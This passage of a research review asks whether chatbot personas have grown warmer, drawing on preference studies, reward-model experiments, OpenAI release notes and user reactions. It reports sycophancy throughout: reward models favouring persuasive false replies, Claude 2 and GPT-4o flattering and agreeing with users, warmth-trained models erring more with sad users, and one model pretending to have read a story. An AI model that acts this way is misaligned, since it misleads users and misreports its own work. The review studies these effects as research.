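Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, looked at a wider range of traits. They took 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, dating from June to August 2024, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which of the two replies showed more of each trait. They then compared these decisions with the votes, using the measure

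strength = Cohen's kappa × share of pairs in which the trait differs.

Suppose one reply is more enthusiastic in 60% of pairs, and voters choose that reply in 60% of those pairs. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20, and the strength is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Both numbers are positive when voters favor the trait and negative when they disfavor it.

| Most rewarded | Strength | Most penalised | Strength |
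|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | Conciseness | −0.09 |
| Length | 0.16 | Avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 | Admitting limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refusing to answer | −0.05 |
| Confident statements | 0.10 | Ending with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

An enthusiastic tone was also on the list of traits but appeared in neither column, so its strength must lie between −0.03 and 0.10. Arena voters may like enthusiasm a little, but they reward headings and length more.

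Raters in other datasets preferred more formal replies. In MultiPref, experts, other people and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same replies, and all favoured more formal language, with strengths of 0.10 to 0.13 for the human groups and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues also found that people in PRISM preferred more polite and less casual replies. Polite, formal replies can be cold, which fits the low warmth scores of preferred replies in the same dataset.

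These strengths describe one trait at a time, but traits often occur together. Long replies, for example, tend to have more formatting and examples. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separated such effects in PRISM, using 29,347 replies that participants had rated from 1 to 100. It compared only replies to the same prompt and adjusted for the model, the order of the replies and 12 features of the text, including positive sentiment and phrases of praise or validation.

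Reply length had the strongest association with ratings. Replies one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. When participants compared two replies from the same model later in the conversations, the association with length fell to 1.84 points.

Adjusting for length matters when measuring the effect of positive wording because friendly sentences make a reply longer. If people reward length, an unadjusted comparison can make friendliness look more popular than it is. But the adjustment can also remove part of a real effect of warmth, as it can in comparisons between versions.

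Chatbot Arena has introduced controls for formatting and sentiment, according to Findeis and colleagues. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot wins 57% of its votes against a rival, a lead of 0.28 in log-odds. If its more positive wording accounts for 0.15 of that lead, the control leaves 0.13, equivalent to 53% of the votes. The control makes the ranking fairer but doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes would still be rewarding the positive wording.

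### Why the results differ

Three of these analyses use HH-RLHF. Its preferred replies scored as less human-sounding on SocioT, but GPT-4 and Gemini rated them as more agreeable. These results are compatible because a reply can agree with someone in cool, formal words. SocioT also covers only the first 300 characters, where greetings and offers of help usually appear, while GPT-4 and Gemini rated whole replies.

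Older collections include many pairs in which one chatbot answered the question and the other failed to, so manner can decide few of those votes. Manner has more influence when both answers are correct and complete, which is more common with current chatbots. A preference for warmth could therefore be stronger now than votes from 2022 to 2024 suggest, but so could a preference for brevity.

Few of the topics in these datasets call for much sympathy. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people preferred more empathetic language when they wanted emotional support. Such conversations can easily have little effect on an average dominated by code and general knowledge.

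It also matters whether the voter is the person who needs help. In the user study, one prompt came from a parent who had to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family. The original model began by saying how sorry it was. The participant preferred the other reply and objected to an AI implying that it was sorry, "since they do not feel things", but the parent might have felt differently.

A vote records a reaction to one exchange. A cheerful opening that pleases someone on the first day may annoy them by the fiftieth, or it may slowly create an attachment that no single vote reveals. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, warmth was more closely related to how much people liked a model, and competence to whether they intended to keep using it. Rewarding immediate approval could therefore produce a different persona than rewarding continued use.

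Thumbs-up ratings have an advantage over hired raters' judgments because they come from real users with real problems. But each user sees only one reply, so researchers can't tell from a click whether the user would have liked a less warm reply just as much. People who click may also differ from those who don't.

### What reward models learn

Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model to predict preferences. Christian and colleagues studied whether the reward model keeps some of the original model's leanings. They tested ten leading reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and the others from Google's Gemma, on 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions were about the worst thing instead.

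They scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer, then compared the ranks of 263 words from a psychological dictionary. Some were agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and the rest were communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. Agency and communion are closely related to competence and warmth.

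Gemma-based reward models ranked communion words higher and agency words lower than Llama-based ones did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the models respond to the meaning of the words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring answers to the positive questions included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

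One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom", so different votes cannot fully explain why reward models favor different words. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the Gemma and Llama language models themselves, even before instruction tuning.

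They also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. The source of the pairs made little difference, but it took about 100,000 or more to offset most of the gap.

That number does not apply to all reward models. Those built from another family, Qwen, leaned even further toward communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close the gap. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because the team used a method that preserves more of the original language model.

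A developer could therefore collect the same kind of votes every year and still get a different reward after switching to a new base model. If the new assistant seemed warmer, that would not show that users had begun to ask for warmth.

The experiment doesn't show how much this would affect ordinary replies. Naming love as the greatest thing in the world expresses a value, and a speaker can do that coldly. A more relevant test would give each reward model many pairs like the two replies about leftover rice, which contain the same facts and advice. If people chose the warm version 55% of the time but the reward model's scores implied 70%, the scores would overstate people's preference for warmth.

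How developers choose a reward model could also push chatbots toward warmth. RewardBench is a popular test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. Its section on ordinary chat makes up a quarter of the total score, and Cheng and colleagues found that the answers marked as better in that section sounded more human. In one case, the answer marked as better began with "Sure, I can help with that!", while the other answered directly. Choosing a reward model by its chat score could therefore favour a friendly tone that voters hadn't asked for.

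Older evidence suggests that a reward model can learn to favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the false reply 45% of the time. A preference for detail therefore probably explains part of the 95% figure.

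### What training changed

The most direct before-and-after comparison also comes from Cheng and colleagues. As a control for their main experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B on 500 preference pairs chosen at random rather than for their tone. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on the pairs without a separate reward model. On a test set of 3,565 prompts, the model sounded less human than it had before training.

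This result is evidence against the idea that preference tuning always makes a model friendlier. But the study measured human-like tone rather than friendliness, and the model was small and had already been trained as an assistant. The method also uses no reward model, so any bias that a reward model might inherit from Gemma or Llama could not have affected the result.

Chatbot text sounds more human than web text, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the later stages of training. This seems to suggest that human feedback does reward warmth, but the difference could have other causes. A chatbot is answering someone, which makes its text more conversational than a typical web page, and examples written by developers could teach the same tone without human feedback.

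Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning, which trains the model to score higher with a reward model. Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which an earlier Claude model wrote up to 32 replies and the same reward model picked the best. With that method, repeating the user's mistake became less common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed to it.

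The best-known case in a released product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it because, as Findeis and colleagues put it, the model was "excessively flattering and agreeing with users". OpenAI described the problem as sycophancy. The case shows that an update can change a persona enough for a company to reverse it, but it doesn't measure warmth or isolate the effect of human feedback.

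### Accident or decision?

Developers can also deliberately make an assistant warmer without human feedback, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, so a warmer release is not evidence that users' votes rewarded warmth.

Deliberately rewarding warmth can also reward sycophancy by accident. Many developers now use AI judges to produce some of the reward, and these judges need grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views, and those for social harmony favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong.

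For each value, the researchers then trained two copies of a small Llama model for 1,000 steps, rewarding one for the value and the other for its opposite. Copies rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for copies rewarded for the opposites and 37.9% for training with a neutral judge. The gap between the two copies was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

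The average gap grew from 0.3 points after ten training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. But the team had picked values that seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows how a developer who asks for support could get extra agreement, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

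Llama 4 Maverick shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a change in a chatbot's persona was accidental or deliberate. In April 2025, an experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena while Meta released a different one to the public. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' replies to the same prompts. The Arena version's replies were more enthusiastic, with a strength of 0.95, meaning that it gave the more enthusiastic reply in nearly every pair. Its replies were also longer (0.97) and engaged more actively with the user (0.95).

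Meta may have chosen this manner to win votes, or training on votes may have produced it. The comparison fits both explanations. If it was chosen to win votes, the extra length and formatting probably helped more than the enthusiasm, judging by Arena votes from the previous summer.

A developer could separate the two causes by training two copies of a model, one on all its preference pairs and the other on an equally large set in which the preferred and rejected replies are equally warm on average. Both copies would have the same base model, instructions and amount of training. If people rated the first copy as warmer, the likely cause would be voters' preference for warmth. If both copies became warmer by the same amount, the cause would more likely be something else, such as the base model or the developer's instructions.

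Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial assistant. They can check whether the company announced a friendlier persona, which would make a deliberate change the more likely explanation. But even an announced change may go further than the company intended. According to Findeis and colleagues, OpenAI traced its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins to flawed personality training.

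## Have released assistants become warmer?

Nobody appears to have scored successive releases of a commercial assistant on a validated warmth scale, so the question has no direct answer. A few studies compared releases on related traits, such as empathy and politeness, and found no steady rise. OpenAI's announcements and users' complaints show that ChatGPT's tone has changed often since early 2025, sometimes twice in a month. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ChatGPT, so the findings may not apply to Claude or Gemini.

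### What the measured comparisons found

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. They called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested their complaint with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every ten-turn script five times, and an LLM judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

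| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance (p = 0.115). If each model's 70 conversations count as independent, the 95% interval for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini runs from −0.13 to 0.33 points. A large drop in empathy is therefore unlikely under the test conditions.

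Those conditions were unlike the ones users complained about. The system prompt for every model included the instruction "Be warm", which could have hidden a difference in their default manner. The researchers also used the developer interface and tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o as the app's default. The scores were close to the maximum, where LLM judges have trouble telling replies apart. The researchers conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handle crises for a loss of empathy, but this is only a guess because they didn't ask any users.

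Findeis and colleagues had an LLM judge compare newer ChatGPT models with GPT-4o, using the same strength measure as in their analysis of votes. For politeness, GPT-5-Chat scored 0.18, GPT-5.1-Chat −0.28 and GPT-5.3-Chat −0.23. Assuming no ties, GPT-5-Chat was more polite than GPT-4o in 59% of pairs, and GPT-5.1-Chat in only 36%.

Politeness therefore rose with GPT-5 and fell with GPT-5.1. Yet users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 as warmer. This would make sense if GPT-5 was polite in a formal, distant way. A researcher who used politeness to measure warmth would probably have got the direction of both changes wrong.

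Findeis and colleagues also measured how much traits changed across each company's releases. The largest changes averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 each for Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT's personality seems to have changed about twice as much as the other two, so its history is a poor guide to theirs. But the figures combine many traits and leave out the direction of change, so they don't show whether Claude or Gemini became warmer.

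*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* reports warmth scores for nine models, and whether they show a decline depends heavily on which models are compared. Warmth falls from 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.19, the highest of the nine, and the gap between the two GPT-4.1 models is larger than the whole decline from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. GPT-5 scored zero, but its replies were too short to judge.

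*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) looked for a trend over a longer period. It collected published personality scores for models released since October 2019, including scores for agreeableness, and fitted a straight line:

score = α + β × years since the first release.

A positive slope (β) would mean that scores rise over time. But the models took only partly overlapping sets of tests, sometimes under different set-ups, so the slope could come from differences in testing. A model's personality score may also differ from the impression its replies make on people.

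### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI's announcements have exact dates, but they describe what the company intended, not how readers judged the result. The table lists the main changes to ChatGPT's default tone described in OpenAI's release notes. The last column is an interpretation of the company's wording.

| Date | Change | Likely effect on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, 2025 | GPT-4o becomes more proactive in conversation | Unclear; OpenAI reverted its latest GPT-4o update on April 29 because replies were too agreeable |
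| August 7 | GPT-5 becomes the default, with a "clear, neutral, and adaptable" style | Cooler, judging by users' feedback |
| August 15 | OpenAI makes GPT-5's default personality "warmer and more familiar" | Warmer |
| October 3 | GPT-5 Instant gets better at supporting people in distress | Perhaps warmer in those conversations |
| November 12 | GPT-5.1 Instant becomes more conversational | Warmer |
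| December 11 | GPT-5.2 Instant keeps the warmer tone of GPT-5.1 Instant | None intended |
| January 22, 2026 | A new system prompt makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational | Perhaps warmer |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes "more measured and grounded in tone" | Perhaps cooler |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases | Unclear |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Unclear |
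| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant gives more direct answers with fewer emojis | Unclear |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes more natural in everyday conversation | Perhaps warmer |
| June 24 | GPT-5.5 Instant gets better at giving advice and adapting when users push back | Unclear |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol gives more focused answers | Unclear |
| September 3 | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Astra, initially to a limited set of organisations | No change of tone announced |
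| October 7 | GPT-6 comes to ordinary chats | No change of tone announced |

The clearest reversal came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, and made warmer on August 15 because users had found it "too reserved and professional". On August 12, OpenAI had already put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users. GPT-5 remained the default, although *Empathy Is Not What Changed* says that OpenAI restored GPT-4o as the default.

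OpenAI described the warmth in its August 15 update as small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" and "Great start", or brief recognition of the user's circumstances. This is narrower than warmth in psychology, because such phrases mainly affect sociability. OpenAI also called the differences subtle, so a test would need many replies to detect them.

OpenAI titled the January 2026 change a "Personality System Prompt Update", which suggests that the company gave the same model new instructions.

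Several announcements describe changes in tone that are not clearly changes in warmth. 9to5Mac, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.3 Instant was aimed at ChatGPT's "cringe" tone. Removing phrases that readers find embarrassing could make a chatbot seem less friendly but more sincere. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promises "a more natural conversational tone", but natural speech can be kind or brusque. According to Android Authority, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant on X as "more fun to talk to" when it updated the model again in June, but a sarcastic chatbot can also be fun.

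The August 2026 update is an example of a change made for other reasons that might affect warmth. In OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a user asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant lists rain, wind and temperature and adds several warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol answers in less than half the space and offers to watch the forecast. Neither reply contains a greeting or a compliment. Some readers may miss the older model's detailed concern for the rider's comfort, while others may find the offer more considerate. One pair of replies chosen by the company isn't enough to tell which reaction is more common.

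OpenAI has also set limits on closeness while making ChatGPT friendlier. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on October 27, 2025, the company added a section to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that the company called the model warmer and more emotionally aware. The two aims are compatible, since an assistant can be kind and still encourage someone to call a friend. But a reader who wanted the assistant's company might give that reply a lower warmth score.

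The release notes for GPT-6 Astra focus on coding, research and long tasks, while those for GPT-6 in chat focus on visual and interactive answers. A release can change an assistant's tone without an announcement, so the lack of one is weak evidence that warmth stayed the same. These entries don't cover the tone of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came later.

### A wider choice of personas

Users can now choose much of ChatGPT's manner. GPT-5 launched with Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd as alternatives to the default personality. OpenAI described Listener as "warm and laid-back" and Robot as "emotionless", so the same product came in both a warm and a cold version.

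OpenAI added personalities to ChatGPT in November 2025, though fewer than its announcement suggested. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) explains that "Friendly" and "Efficient" were new names for Listener and Robot. Only Professional, Candid and Quirky were new, bringing the total to seven alternatives to the default. OpenAI removed Nerdy in March 2026.

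Since December 19, 2025, users have also been able to adjust ChatGPT's warmth directly, with separate controls for enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists. Separating warmth from enthusiasm makes sense, because a calm reply can be caring. OpenAI hasn't shown that the warmth control changes how warm readers find the replies.

The choice of settings followed from a stated policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on October 14, 2025 that a coming version of ChatGPT could behave more like GPT-4o, as quoted in a timeline of ChatGPT's development by Kirgis and colleagues. He said it could also act like a friend, but "only if you want".

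With so many settings, "How warm is ChatGPT?" has at least two answers. Suppose the default persona scores 5.0 on a seven-point scale in both of two years. In the second year, 30% of users choose a warmer setting that scores 6.0, and 10% choose a cooler one that scores 4.0. The average user then gets

0.60 × 5.0 + 0.30 × 6.0 + 0.10 × 4.0 = 5.2.

A test of the default setting would correctly find no change, although the average user now has a warmer assistant. Outsiders can't calculate the average warmth across users because only the company knows how many people use each setting.

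### What users' reactions can show

Users often react strongly when a chatbot's personality changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The first was in February 2023, when the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The second was in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default.

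The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, around 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though using these terms doesn't mean a user had been diagnosed with a condition.

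The study is good evidence that many people noticed the updates and that some were distressed. Given their timing, the complaints were probably related to the updates. But the complaints don't show how much warmth changed, or even that warmth was what changed.

Replika's update removed one kind of conversation, and some users took this as romantic rejection. The chatbot could have stayed just as kind in every other conversation and still caused the same grief. An earlier study, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. How strongly users react may therefore depend more on their attachment than on the size of the change.

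ChatGPT's update changed many things at once, so a count of negative posts combines complaints about lost warmth with complaints about other problems. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) missed a model that had "felt warmer—like a friend of my heart", but an English-speaking user complained of weak reasoning and contradictions. The Reddit posts in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) are similarly mixed. One person compared GPT-5 to a "Stepford version" of its former self, and another objected that it had pretended to read a story. After the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had presented as warmer, users complained about nonsensical answers and about the app ignoring their choice of model.

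Some of what people missed may have been their history with the model rather than its manner. Kirgis and colleagues note complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten users' earlier rapport with ChatGPT and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. A stranger reading one reply from each model would not detect that loss, which could help explain why users reported a colder assistant while an LLM judge found no drop in empathy.

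The mix of people posting can also change. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in the month before an update, 200 of them negative. The next month, regular members post as before, but 194 people who rarely write each post a complaint. The negative share rises from 20% to 33% (394 of 1,194), which matches the rise in the ChatGPT forum, even though no regular member has changed their mind. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users choose to take part and are more likely to be heavy users, and expects their reactions to be more extreme than the average person's.

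A post on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, summarises an MIT Media Lab analysis of five online communities for users of AI companions. The researchers found that users' distress after an update depended less on the technical change than on how they interpreted it. Some believed that their companion still existed but that the company had trapped or censored it. Two groups of users could therefore react very differently to the same new replies.

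Not all complaints are about too little warmth. OpenAI's August 2025 update to make GPT-5 friendlier also met a backlash, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. A company that follows the loudest complaints could therefore make its assistant warmer one month and cooler the next. To learn whether the replies had changed, researchers would need blind ratings of saved replies from both versions, ideally including ratings from people who said they missed the old one.

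### Does "drift" describe the record?

Most of the documented changes to ChatGPT were sudden and deliberate, and some were brief, unlike "drift" in the everyday sense of slow, unplanned movement in one direction. OpenAI reverted the overly agreeable GPT-4o four days after announcing its April 2025 changes, and it replaced GPT-5's original manner after eight days. The more conversational GPT-5.2 Instant of January 2026 lasted 19 days before OpenAI made its tone more measured. A researcher who tested ChatGPT once a year would have missed these changes, and the result could have depended on the week of the test.

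The announcements can't be added up to find the overall direction, because each compares a version only with the one before it. If two "warmer" updates each raised warmth by 0.2 points and one "more measured" update lowered it by 0.5, the assistant would end up 0.1 points colder, even though most of the announcements described it as getting warmer. The announcements also don't show whether today's ChatGPT is warmer than GPT-4o was, which is what the #keep4o protesters cared about.

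ChatGPT's warmth seems to have risen and fallen rather than increased steadily, although the evidence for this comes from OpenAI's wording, not from warmth ratings. The growing range of persona settings is the best-documented change, because anyone can see them in the menu. The default persona may also have become warmer, since a company can make it friendlier while offering a colder alternative.

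Warmth drift, meaning a lasting change between versions, is still a useful idea, but measuring it in an assistant with adjustable warmth takes more than one series of scores. A researcher could track the default, warmest and coolest settings separately. If the default stayed at 5.0 while the coolest setting fell from 4.5 to 3.8 and the warmest rose from 5.5 to 6.1, the assistant would offer a wider range of warmth without having become warmer by default.

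## Does a warmer assistant become less accurate or more sycophantic?

Training a model to be much warmer can make it less accurate and, to a smaller extent, more sycophantic. The best evidence is an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which *Nature* published in April 2026. They retrained five models to write more warmly, and all five gave more wrong answers afterwards. Other researchers have since found similar drops in accuracy in small models retrained without any added warmth, so the retraining itself may cause part of the drop. Some ways of adding warmth seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, so a warmth score alone isn't enough to tell whether a new release has become less reliable.

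### How the researchers added warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with equal shares of six kinds of exchange, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions not to change the facts. They then used the new replies for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, on five models: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

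An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o was to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and validate the user's feelings. These instructions probably add far more warmth than a typical product update does. Validating a feeling is also close to endorsing a belief, and a model may not learn the difference from examples.

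SocioT Warmth, the score based on phrases such as "the friend said", rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer than those of the originals.

The human check was necessary because SocioT can be wrong about individual replies. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared SocioT with human ratings of empathy. It agreed with people about which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and SocioT's average scores were higher for all three of their warmth-trained models than for the originals. Still, anyone who wants to use SocioT as a second score should first test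 it on the kind of replies they plan to compare.

### More wrong answers, especially for sad users

The models answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time. One warm model, asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

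Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. This is a substantial change, since the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test.

The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

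These averages combine models with very different results. The table shows how many points each model's error rate rose after warmth training, using figures from the 2025 version.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user who states a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
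| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

The gap widened in three models when users were sad, but narrowed in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. GPT-4o was the most accurate model to begin with and lost the least accuracy with sad users. All five models date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current assistants is unknown.

### How much of this is sycophancy?

To test for sycophancy, the researchers had users state a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'.

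Most of that gap reflects a general loss of accuracy rather than sycophancy. In the 2025 version, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors across all messages that contained no false belief. False beliefs added another 3.4 points, so the warm models also became more sycophantic.

### What the controls rule out

Retraining can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further tests.

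The first check was for general damage. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8b, whose knowledge score fell from 64% to 55%. The larger models had therefore not simply lost their abilities. But the knowledge test was multiple choice, so it could have missed a decline in how well the models used their knowledge in conversation.

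Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors from warmth. Warm replies were 143 characters shorter on average, but each extra 100 characters was associated with only 0.32 points fewer errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most informative control trained models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Across Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, the effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Neither the choice of conversations nor retraining in general can easily explain why their warm versions did worse. However, the cold replies were also direct and concise, which may have helped accuracy. The researchers did not train a cold version of Mistral-Small, which had the largest loss on plain questions, and they did not train any model on the original replies.

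Finally, they asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of retraining the model. Qwen-32b's error rate still rose by 2 to 5 points on questions without a false belief and by 6 to 12 points on questions with one. Damage from retraining can't explain this increase. But Llama-70b became slightly more accurate in all nine conditions without a false belief, so the effect of warmth on accuracy depends on the model.

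The researchers left refusals out of most of the analysis, which slightly complicates the comparison. The original Llama-70b declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version declined only 50. If the original skipped difficult questions that the warm version attempted, the comparison was unfair to the warm version. But even if every extra answer was wrong, this would account for only about 4 percentage points of the warm version's medical error rate.

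Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every method of adding warmth has these effects. They note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that real messages may rarely combine a factual question with an emotional disclosure. But the effects could be larger in practice, because companion apps may train on more intimate conversations than the study used.

### Retraining without warmth also cost accuracy

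Shi and colleagues added the missing control. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of ChatGPT data, using either the original replies or warm versions of them. The table shows the three models' average share of correct answers.

| Test | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
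| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on warm replies lowered accuracy no more than training on the original ones. Shi and colleagues argue that the root cause of the drop is the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests, rather than warmth.

That conclusion is reasonable for their models but doesn't overturn the *Nature* result. Small models seem especially easy to damage, as Llama-8b's lower knowledge score suggests, and Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations. Damage from retraining could have hidden a smaller effect of warmth. Retraining did little harm to the larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold replies, so warmth remains the more likely cause there.

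The replication also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Before any training, its three models resisted the user's view in only 4% to 6% of test cases, so they had almost no room to become more sycophantic.

A second experiment by the same team gives some evidence against uniform warmth. They built 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests and wrote two versions of each reply. One was always warm, while the other matched its tone to the subject, for example by being direct for mathematics, firm for prompts that invited sycophancy, and warm for emotional support. The next table shows how often the models stayed honest when a prompt pressured them to contradict their own beliefs.

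| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models were less honest when their tone was always warm than when it varied. The test had only 125 questions, so the 7-point gap for DeepSeek could be due to chance, but that is less likely for the other two models' gaps. The varied version also included examples of firm disagreement, which may have helped as much as the reduced warmth did.

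### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

None of the always-warm models in that second experiment lost more than 3 points of factual accuracy on misconceptions, general knowledge or medicine. This may be partly because they had trained on similar questions, and partly because the training added little warmth. On a test of replies to people seeking counselling, an LLM judge's scores rose slightly for two of the models (3.47 to 3.61 and 3.55 to 3.64) and fell for the third (3.95 to 3.56). Other automated scores in the paper showed more consistent gains in empathy.

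Asking for warmth only where it suits the conversation looks more promising than asking for it in every reply. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its general knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. Of the eight prompts they tried, one that reserved warmth for emotional content produced the highest general knowledge score.

The choice of training examples matters too. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained models on kind, calming replies to difficult users. The models became warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests.

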